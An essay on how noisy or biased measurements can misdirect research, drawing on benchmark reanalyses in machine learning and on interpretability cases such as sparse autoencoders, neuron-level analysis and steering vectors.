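Lower standards can misdirect a field rather than only delay it, because they weaken the retests that would otherwise bring it back to the better method. This requires that careers depend on the number of positive results and that new groups copy the groups that publish most. Academic alignment research plausibly meets both conditions to some extent. These conditions seem less likely to hold inside a company that uses its own methods, because the people who deploy the model may find that a training method doesn't work in practice, despite good test results. But the company may notice too late, or not at all, if the failure is rare or hard to see.

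### How far replication corrects errors

*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, models how much retesting a field needs when standards stay fixed. Each hypothesis has a tally of published positive results minus published negative ones. Replication gradually raises the tallies of true hypotheses and lowers those of false ones.

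Most hypotheses with a tally of two are true under good conditions, where one hypothesis in ten is true, studies have 80% power, and the false positive rate is 5%. If instead one in a thousand is true, power is 60%, the false positive rate is 10%, and many negative results stay unpublished, a hypothesis needs a tally of five or more before it is likely to be true. Low power and frequent false positives make both first results and replications unreliable.

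McElreath and Smaldino found that replication still helps when its power is only 50%, as long as true hypotheses gain support more often than they lose it. Typical alignment tests may not meet this condition. In 20 tests with 14% power, a method that cuts the failure rate from 50% to 45% would succeed about 3 times, and a useless method about once. A reader who simply counted successes and failures would reject both methods, and would become more confident in rejecting them with every new test.

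Pooling the data fixes this. Twenty tests of 150 prompts each provide 3,000 prompts per method, and a single analysis of all of them would detect the improvement 97% of the time, assuming that the tests use different prompts and that training runs don't vary much. How researchers combine the same 20 tests can therefore determine whether they permanently settle on the worse method. Alignment researchers often test in different ways, which makes pooling difficult, so they may well just count the papers that found an effect.

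McElreath and Smaldino also conclude, surprisingly, that leaving initial negative results unpublished often does little harm. Most new ideas in their model are wrong, so publishing every initial failure would draw replication effort towards ideas that are mostly false. Failed replications are much more valuable and should be published. This advice makes sense if the aim is for most well-supported ideas to be true, but it is worse for a field that would be badly harmed by losing its few best ideas, because nobody retests a failure they have never heard of. McElreath and Smaldino suspect that they exaggerate the benefit of leaving these results unpublished, since their model ignores the effort researchers waste by unknowingly repeating each other's failures.

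Journals can also distort what a community believes by choosing which results to publish. In *Publish or Perish*, Mancoridis, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) simulated ten scientists who sampled from 30 options with unknown success rates over 15 generations, while journals published a fifth of their reports. The published record was less accurate when journals gave more weight to surprising or positive results. Giving more weight to the amount of data behind a report made little difference. The simulation measured the accuracy of the record, not how scientists choose what to work on, but a field that used such a record to allocate its effort would base those decisions partly on its errors.

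### How laboratories actually divide their effort

The most pessimistic results in Zollman's model depend on researchers always working on what looks best. Evidence about what real laboratories do is limited, partly because few publish their day-to-day decisions. Zhuo, in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, studied an exception, the Protein Structure Initiative, which the US National Institutes of Health ran from 2000 to 2015 at a cost of $1.3 billion. Its labs tried to determine protein structures, and they published records of nearly one million experimental trials on more than 300,000 projects. About 98% failed.

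Zhuo compared the labs' choices with several rules for bandit problems. A greedy rule, which always picks the option with the best expected result, described them poorly. The best fit was a version of a rule called UCB1, which adds a bonus for options that have had few trials. In its standard form, the rule scores each option as

average result + √(2 ln N / J),

where N is the total number of trials so far and J is the number of trials of that option. Suppose one project has had 5 successes in 100 trials and another has had none in 10. The first scores 0.05 + 0.31, or 0.36, and the second scores 0 + 0.97, so the rule picks the second, even though it has never succeeded. The labs' version also reduced the bonus over time.

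The bonus prevents the kind of permanent mistake that Zollman describes. An option that does badly at first keeps the same J while N grows, so its score slowly rises until somebody tries it again. Zhuo also simulated how the labs would have done under other rules, and the greedy rules did worse in every lab. One major lab could have gained up to 28% by first exploring for a fixed period and then committing to the best options.

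These results are evidence against the assumption that laboratories simply pursue whatever looks best, though they come from a few large labs in one programme. They also depend on Zhuo's assumption that the labs' decisions were a bandit problem, which the lab managers broadly confirmed. Only projects on a lab's list could earn a bonus, and the study doesn't cover how the labs drew up those lists.

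Protein labs also had advantages over alignment researchers that probably encouraged exploration. A single trial was a tiny part of a lab's work, and managers could spread their trials over thousands of projects. An alignment team that retries a rejected approach may have to commit several people for months and still end up with only a noisy score. The team could therefore explore much less than the protein labs did, even if it valued exploration just as highly.

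## What happened in other parts of machine learning that chased noisy benchmarks?

In several parts of machine learning, researchers reported large improvements for years, but most of the improvement disappeared when someone compared the methods under equal conditions. The main reason was usually uneven tuning and rarely noise. Researchers had tuned their new method carefully and compared it with an old one that nobody had tuned, and repeating such a comparison gives the same wrong answer. On large benchmarks such as ImageNet, however, the ranking of models held up well on new data.

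### Old methods that nobody had tuned

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one bird photograph finds others of the same species. Papers from the late 2010s often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retrained the contrastive loss and 13 other methods with the same network, the same procedure for choosing settings, and ten training runs each. The contrastive loss scored highest of the fourteen on bird photographs, where the closest match was the right species 68.1% of the time. The best later methods beat it by less than 4 points on cars (85.5% against 81.8%) and product photographs (76.2% against 73.1%).

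Noise can't account for the rest. The ten-run averages for birds had 95% confidence intervals of about 0.3 points on either side, so single runs of a method varied with a standard deviation of only about half a point. The low scores for the old methods seem to come partly from a 2016 paper whose code used a small fraction of the available image pairs. In a batch of 32 images, it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied these scores instead of rerunning the methods. One widely cited paper also started from a better network than its competitors had used. On the bird photographs, that network scored 48.7% before any further training, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network.

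Papers on recommender systems, which suggest films or articles that a user might like, had similar problems. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce the results of 18 neural network methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and succeeded with only seven. Tuned versions of simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011.

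Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues think that repeating the same experiments would have changed these results very little in most cases. They blame the choice and tuning of the baselines, along with some mistakes in evaluation. For instance, one method did 50% better than the best simple method on the training and test split its inventors had published, but that split didn't look random. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, the method did slightly worse at the same task than recommending the most popular films to everybody.

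New methods can keep improving on one another while all of them remain worse than an old one. A 2015 neural method for recommending scientific articles found about 5% of the relevant articles in its first 50 suggestions, and a later neural method tested against it found about 8%. A simple method that used the same kinds of information found more than 18%. Anyone who compared only the two neural methods would have seen progress. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, a follow-up by some of the researchers who made this comparison, extended it to 12 reproducible neural methods and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them.

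The most recent example concerns optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, and papers proposing alternatives have mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately on models of several sizes. They defined the speedup as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the alternative needs. No alternative had a speedup above 1.4. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best speedups were only about 1.1, and the resulting models did no better on other tests than those trained with AdamW.

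The baseline again explains much of the difference. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW twice as fast on a small model, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for its rivals.

This problem had been known for years. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Schmidt and colleagues, which found that unequal tuning could explain most of the speedups claimed at the time. They conclude that fair tuning is still the exception. They also note that the people training large models had mostly kept AdamW, although the developers of Kimi K2 used a version of Muon, a rival optimizer. The false gains therefore probably harmed researchers more than they harmed the people who train large models.

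### Luck in tuning and testing

Noise played a larger part in image generation. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers proposed many variants after the first GAN appeared in 2014. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared two versions of the original with five newer variants, using the same network architecture and trying 100 random hyperparameter settings for each. They retrained each method's best setting 50 times with new random seeds. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the better of the two original versions.

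WGAN, one of the newer models, did somewhat better in their results than this conclusion suggests. It had a better average than the original on all four sets of images, although the two were practically equal on handwritten digits.

Lucic and colleagues found that a worse method with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. Reporting only the best result makes such comparisons even less reliable. On photographs of celebrities, repeated runs of the original method averaged 55.0 (lower is better), with a standard deviation of 3.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, a researcher could run the same method 50 times, report the best run, and appear to have improved the score by about 7 points. Reporting the average over all runs would prevent this, but it would not correct for one method having been tuned more than another.

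Five years later, *StudioGAN* (2022) put 30 existing GANs into one software library and compared them on a large scale, but still warned about practices that make comparisons unfair. Most work on image generation has since moved from GANs to diffusion models, so which GAN variant was best matters much less now.

In domain generalization, researchers train a model on some kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and test it on another, such as cartoons. They had spent about a decade developing special methods for this when *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data. Ordinary training scored an average of 67.0% across seven data sets, and the best special method scored 67.2%. Under two other ways of choosing the settings, no method beat ordinary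 training by more than one percentage point.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also checked whether a method might win only because its random search for settings had been lucky. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. On one data set, the nine methods scored between 82.8% and 86.0%, with standard errors of 0.2 to 1.5 points over the three repeats. A single study could easily have ranked these methods in a different order by luck.

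Unfair comparisons could produce much larger differences. On one artificial data set, a method called IRM scored 70% and ordinary training scored 59% when researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain. When they used only data from the training domains, both methods scored 52%. If researchers had used test-domain data to choose the settings for IRM but not for ordinary training, they would have reported a gain of 18 points, and repeating the experiment with new random seeds would have produced a similar gain.

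(Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinary training also beat every previously published result, but they used a larger network than most earlier papers had. They say themselves that this doesn't refute the earlier work, since some of the special methods might improve with the same network.)

Other researchers soon adopted their test software. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption*, a 2021 paper, used it to compare its proposed method with 18 others under the same conditions. But its authors noticed that the published code and seeds led to different settings, and so did not reproduce the published results.

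### Thirty maths problems

Noise was largest in a recent case. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length, and smaller models trained on its answers. Other groups soon reported that further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made the small models better at maths. By April, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, had retested many of them. A popular test was the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, on which a single extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. They ran each model ten times on that exam and on the 2025 one, with these average scores:

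| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (1.5 billion parameters) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

On the 2024 exam, the standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points for the starting model and 6.0 for Open-RS1. If two such models were equally good and a group ran each once, the group would see a false gain of at least 10 points for the new model about one time in ten. DeepScaleR's advantage of about 8 points is much harder to explain by luck because it appeared on both exams.

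Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce the gains of 10% to 15% that the Open-RS developers had reported for their models. A difference in set-up seems a more likely explanation than luck in the answers. Changing the temperature moved some models' scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8. According to the same paper's summary of earlier work, the Open-RS developers had averaged 32 answers per problem, which would have reduced the noise from luck to about 1 point.

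Ten runs don't remove all the luck either, because every run used the same 30 problems and the same trained model. FastCuRL's advantage over the starting model fell from 7.6 points on the 2024 exam to 4.7 on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign that FastCuRL's training had fitted the older exam too closely. But the 2.9-point fall is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

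Some of the gains from reinforcement learning were far too large to be noise. One method raised the score of a small model without DeepSeek's extra training from 51.7% to 73.5% on a test of 500 problems. All the models tested were small and from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger training runs at leading companies.

### Scores that fell and rankings that held

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. Many people suspected that the best models had adapted to the images in those tests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this with new images, collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible.

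Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, the model that had ranked first came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first. These two had scored within half a point of each other on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones. AlexNet, an early neural network for the task, ranked 64th both times.

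Chance can't explain the fall in accuracy, because with 10,000 new images the sampling error was at most about 1 point. Overuse of the old images doesn't explain it well either. The latest models lost the least accuracy, when they should have lost the most if models had been improving only on those particular images. Each point gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images.

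Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They had asked people online whether each candidate image showed the right object, and small changes in how they used the answers to select images had a large effect on models' scores. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test when the researchers kept the images that the most people had recognised, and 12 points lower when they matched the original images as closely as possible.

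They also give a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the ranking. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of classifying an image correctly is Φ(s − difficulty), the classifier's accuracy on the whole test is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Suppose σ is 1, classifier A has a skill of 1.2 and classifier B has a skill of 0.9. If the average difficulty is 0, A scores 80% and B scores 74%. If it rises to 0.5, A scores 69% and B scores 61%. Both lose more than 10 points, but A's lead grows from 6 points to 8. A researcher who used the old test to choose between them would have chosen the better classifier but overestimated its accuracy on the new test by 11 points.

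Evidence from public competitions is similar. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could see their scores on one test set throughout, but the organisers decided the final ranking with a second set that they used only once. The study found little evidence that competitors had substantially overfitted to the first set.

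These results are better than one might expect from statistical theory. If researchers test k models on n images without using earlier scores to design later models, the largest error in any score is on the order of √(log k/n). If they do use earlier scores, the largest error can be on the order of √(k/n) in the worst case. For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 test images, these formulas give about 1 and 14 percentage points.

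Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the worst case didn't happen partly because models tend to make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. An unusual set of images therefore tends to shift all their scores together, just as a shared set of prompts does. Mania and colleagues expect other explanations to play a part too. For example, researchers may pay attention only to models that beat the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the test images from the others.

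The amount of luck that remains depends on the size of the test. If two models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on a share d of a test's n items, the chance difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(d/n). With d at 15%, as for the ImageNet models, this is 0.17 points on 50,000 images. It would be 3.2 points on 150 safety prompts and 7.1 points on 30 maths problems. ImageNet's good record is therefore weak evidence that small tests rank models correctly. A test of 150 prompts might correctly rank models that differ by 10 points, but it would often misrank models that differ by only 2.

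### The choice of benchmark

Recht and colleagues' model gives each classifier a single skill level, so a harder test can't change how they rank. In practice, one method may be better at some tasks and worse at others. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue that a method can seem superior for reasons other than its quality, including which tasks a field happens to use. They found that choosing different tasks could significantly change how methods compared, and warn that this might bias progress.

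In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, for example, no method came first on more than two of the five data sets of real images. One special method, DANN, beat ordinary training by 1.3 points on one of these data sets and lost to it by 2.8 points on another. The standard errors were 0.3 points or less, so both differences are probably real. A field that had tested on only one of these two data sets would have preferred or dropped DANN depending on which one it used.

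This is noise only in a limited sense. Chance differences in which tasks were picked would average out if researchers kept drawing new tasks at random from all those they cared about. When a field uses one benchmark for years, those differences act like a bias, as with a shared set of prompts. If the benchmark leaves out the tasks that matter most, the problem is validity.

Sometimes studies disagree because they tested different conditions. Wen and colleagues found that Muon trained models faster than another new optimizer, Mars, while a study by Semenov and colleagues at about the same time found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. They used large batches, which suit a lab with many chips, while Semenov and colleagues used small ones in their most thorough experiments. If this explanation is right,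 a lab with a few chips and a lab with a hundred could correctly choose different optimizers.

### How the mistakes ended

More papers of ordinary quality did not correct the worst of these mistakes. In metric learning, they spread the error by copying the old methods' low scores. In recommender systems, researchers began to use weak neural methods as baselines for new ones. Only unusually thorough studies exposed the false gains, after about four years in these two fields and about a decade in domain generalization. This pattern fits misdirected research, but the misdirection came mostly from bias rather than noise.

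The harm also varied by field. In metric learning and domain generalization, the new methods were about as good as the old ones, so researchers lost time but ended up with methods that worked. Many of the neural recommenders were both worse and slower to run than the simple methods they were supposed to replace.

Where noise was a serious problem, correction could be quick. Hochlehnert and colleagues published their retest about three months after R1's release. They could do this because the models were free to download and running one ten times on 30 problems takes little computing. Retraining models takes far more. Lucic and colleagues estimate that reproducing their GAN experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics chip, and few groups would use that much computing to check other people's results. On ImageNet, the test was large enough for the rankings to be mostly right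 from the start.

In these fields, noise alone seems to have caused delay more often than misdirection, while weak baselines caused lasting mistakes. The sample is uneven, though. People are more likely to retest a field when they already suspect its results, so false gains may be less common elsewhere. The favourable evidence comes mainly from famous benchmarks and public competitions, where many people run the same test.

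The retests are also much better at exposing false successes than at finding good methods that failed by chance. They restored the reputation of some rejected methods, such as the contrastive loss, but those were well-known older methods that new papers kept including for comparison. If noise had led researchers to abandon a better new method after its first experiment, none of these studies would have found it.

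## Has noise moved effort between approaches within alignment research?

There is no well-documented case of noise moving effort between approaches. The clearest shifts of effort have come in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, where researchers acted on effects that later turned out to be smaller than first reported. But the estimates mostly shrank because someone added a missing comparison or measured something different, not because of noise, and repeating the original experiments would have given the same misleading answer. The evidence is thin because research teams seldom publish their reasons for taking up or dropping an approach.

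Noise caused a shift in effort between approaches only if an influential result shrank or vanished when somebody retested it, and more of the same measurement, such as extra prompts or training runs, would have changed what people decided to work on. If a result shrank on retest, but a hundred repeats of the original experiment would have supported the original decision, the cause was bias, a missing baseline or poor validity.

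The question about more measurement takes some judgement to answer, because it concerns experiments that nobody ran. It is easiest to answer when the original gap was far larger than chance error, or when the retest changed what researchers measured and not just how often they measured it.

### The bet on sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text through layers that contain neurons, each of which produces one number. Around 2020, researchers studying an image model reported individual neurons that each responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

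A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It approximates the list of numbers x inside the model as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, and each f is the strength of that direction in the current text. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises using many directions at once, so only a few of the f's differ from zero for any one word. Researchers hoped that each direction, also called a latent or feature, would match one concept that a person could recognise.

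*The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls a vivid early example, a combination of neurons that represented God in a model with only 512 neurons, and says that tens of millions of dollars then went into the field. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that by early 2025 SAEs had been the "hot topic" of the field for a year and a half, and that few studies had rigorously compared them with standard methods.

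So the investment rested on a theory, some striking examples and a lot of hope. The available scores measured how closely an SAE reproduced the model's internal numbers, and a good score meant less than it seemed to. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's numbers with an SAE's approximation usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported this loss on a scale that made it look small. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

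*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later confirmed that this score can mislead, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features, which measuring the 71% more precisely would not have revealed.

Scores for how understandable the latents are can have a similar flaw. The usual method rates a random sample of latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticised it in 2025 for ignoring how often each latent fires. Suppose an SAE has 9,900 understandable latents that each fire on one word in 10,000, and 100 unintelligible ones that each fire on one word in ten. A random sample, however large, would suggest that about 99% of the latents are understandable, but only about 9% of the firings would come from understandable latents.

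### Simple methods did better

Several groups compared SAEs with simple baselines in early 2025. One of these comparisons, AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested ways of detecting concepts inside a model and steering its output towards them. Prompting the model to write about a concept steered it better than any method that altered its internal activity, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

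In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's internal numbers. Some probes used SAE latents, and others were standard ones such as logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the original numbers. They chose difficult conditions in which they thought SAEs should have an advantage, but the SAE probes did not consistently do better.

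A few months earlier, the same researchers had posted more favourable results. Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs had "initially tricked" them several times, and that the improvement disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to beat the baselines, which makes their account of the reversal more credible. The problem was the lack of a strong baseline, as in the metric learning and recommender papers, and more data with the same weak baseline would have kept favouring SAEs.

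Luck may also have played a part. SAEs did beat the baselines on some individual datasets, and Kantamneni and colleagues observe that the earlier successes in the literature each studied a single example in detail. If SAE probes were really worse than a baseline on every dataset by one standard error of the difference, they would still score higher on about 16% of datasets. With 20 independent datasets, there would be a 97% chance that they scored higher on at least one, and someone who wrote up only that dataset would report a success.

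Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs had a real advantage by combining several methods into ensembles. Adding SAEs should have helped if they were reliably better on some kinds of data, but the researchers could not design ensembles with SAEs that consistently beat ensembles of baselines alone. Some of the individual wins were therefore probably luck. How many of the earlier published successes were lucky is unknown, because nobody has counted the unpublished attempts.

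### Google DeepMind's decision

The Google DeepMind team had done a lot of work on SAEs and wanted to know whether they let people do anything they could not already do. Smith and colleagues chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts as the test task. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful latents to generalise well, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

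An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used one SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents fit that data but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Noise in the choice of prompts can hardly explain this, because with 3,850 test prompts the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 0.8 points. The test included only two unseen jailbreaks, so it is weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general than the number of prompts suggests. But the SAE probes would have needed very different results on other jailbreaks to match a nearly perfect competitor.

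Noise did affect a smaller choice in the same project. Smith and colleagues tried several ways of training SAEs on chat data and found no statistically significant differences between most of them on the harmful-intent task, so they recommended the easiest. If another method was slightly better, the recommendation lost little performance.

The team then lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. It called its own results disheartening, "but not enough to pivot on their own". It also cited the shortage of convincing successes, as well as negative results from three other projects, on probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something).

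Combining evidence in this way protects well against noise. If four independent projects each had a one in five chance of misleading the team by luck, all four would do so only about once in 600 times. Combining evidence protects less well against a bias the projects share, and these projects were not fully independent. Kantamneni and Engels did their work in a mentoring programme under Nanda, who also signed the Google DeepMind post.

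Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that the negative results share a limitation, which is that they come from using SAEs to act on concepts people already know. They accept that SAEs may be poor at this, but consider them especially good at finding concepts that nobody had thought of. By contrast, a team that trains a probe for harmful intent must already know that it wants to detect harmful intent. If Peng, Movva and colleagues are right, the 2025 comparisons have a validity problem because they tested the wrong use of SAEs, and repeating them would not have improved the results for SAEs.

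Google DeepMind's experience partly supports this. Using SAEs, the team noticed formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe might have used as a shortcut. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found these differences without SAEs given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods.

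Another defence of SAEs is evidence that different SAEs share many features. Many researchers believed that an SAE's features changed a lot with its size, which would make any discovery from a single SAE partly an accident. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. Many of the features in the small SAEs appeared in all the larger ones, and SAEs trained on different data shared the features that were common in both datasets. This makes noise less of a worry, though the SAEs came from only two models, both of which turn text into numerical summaries rather than chat.

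Some work on SAEs has also continued. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and reports a new variety. Whether Google DeepMind was right to cut back depends on what SAEs are for, and retesting them with the same probes would not settle that.

### Neurons get a second hearing

Many researchers stopped trying to understand neurons one at a time when they turned to SAEs. Retests in other parts of machine learning seldom show what happened to a new approach after it was rejected, but in this case several groups went back to studying individual neurons in late 2026.

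The best-known is Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) writes that he now thinks he and his colleagues misread that evidence. They had published one circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. He says that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, that nothing later in the network uses the supposed combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another.

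The last layer of that image model, InceptionV1, had also looked hopeless because almost none of its neurons could be interpreted. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Language models show a similar contrast. A project he started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable on its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

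In the case of the circuit, more of the old measurements might have kept researchers working on neurons. Relying on one example is a sampling problem, since which example a team finds first is partly luck. If the team had looked for ten more circuits of the same kind and found none, it might have doubted superposition much earlier. But according to Cammarata, the team had also misread the circuit it had, and it might have misread others in the same way.

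The other evidence would have stayed the same. Inspecting more neurons in the old InceptionV1 with the old tools would have turned up more neurons that made no sense, and repeating the 2023 project would presumably have given another figure near 1.7%. Many researchers had also based their understanding of neural networks on InceptionV1, so its peculiarities acted like a shared bias in their results.

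*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, shows how much the interpretation of a neuron depends on what researchers measure. Earlier researchers had mostly collected the texts that made a neuron fire. Judged that way, one neuron in a Llama model seems to have no coherent role, because it is active on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap looked at what the neuron contributes to the model's output, and in both cases it was the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Collecting more of the texts would have made the neuron's role look even less coherent.

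They used this approach on three objections that had turned researchers away from neurons:

- Single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- Concepts seemed to change form from one layer to the next. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
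- Facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. They agree, but found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so that a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

Some of this work came before Cammarata's essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Arora and Wu had also led the AxBench comparison. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, lists a number of researchers who had kept studying neurons in the meantime. The approach lost most of its followers, but those who stayed probably made it easier to revive.

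Some researchers doubt the revival. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position in between. Linsefors expects little superposition in the neurons, partly because it would cause too much interference, but she does expect something like it in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a model's layers pass information. If so, neurons could be readable, but researchers might still need SAEs or something similar for the rest of the model.

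The new figures also have problems. For each word, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons in one model and switched off the rest, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per word rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

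In the model it tested, Goodfire had left a group of neurons switched on and excluded them from the total. When inneratom-ai included them for that model, the share was 12% to 18%, depending on the method for choosing which neurons to keep. All these differences come from which models and neurons are counted, not from noise. Cammarata similarly acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on how weak an activation is included and on what is regarded as a single job.

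This criticism came less than three weeks after Goodfire's paper. The models were free to download, and nobody had to train anything. The original mistake, if it was one, lasted several years.

It is still unclear how much the field lost by neglecting neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's SAEs had also performed worse than such a classifier. For someone who only wants to catch harmful requests, the choice between neurons and SAEs may matter less than advocates of either suggest.

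### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. In the simplest version, a researcher records the model's internal numbers on examples that show a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and on examples that don't. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages. While the model is answering a new prompt, the researcher replaces its internal numbers h with

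h + αv,

where α sets how hard to push. Early results were promising for refusal, harmlessness and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Later tests were less favourable. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector varied greatly between inputs, and that for some behaviours it often pushed the model the wrong way. Repeating the test would not average out most of this variation, though it resembles noise in a table of results.

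Suppose a vector raises the chance of the desired answer by 10 percentage points on average, and its effect varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the vector lowers that chance on 37% of inputs. A test with 50 inputs has a standard error of 4.2 points, so its estimate of the average effect could fall anywhere from about 2 to 18 points. With 5,000 inputs the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the vector still lowers the chance of the desired answer on 37% of inputs. A lab that looked only at the average could measure it very precisely and still adopt an unreliable method.

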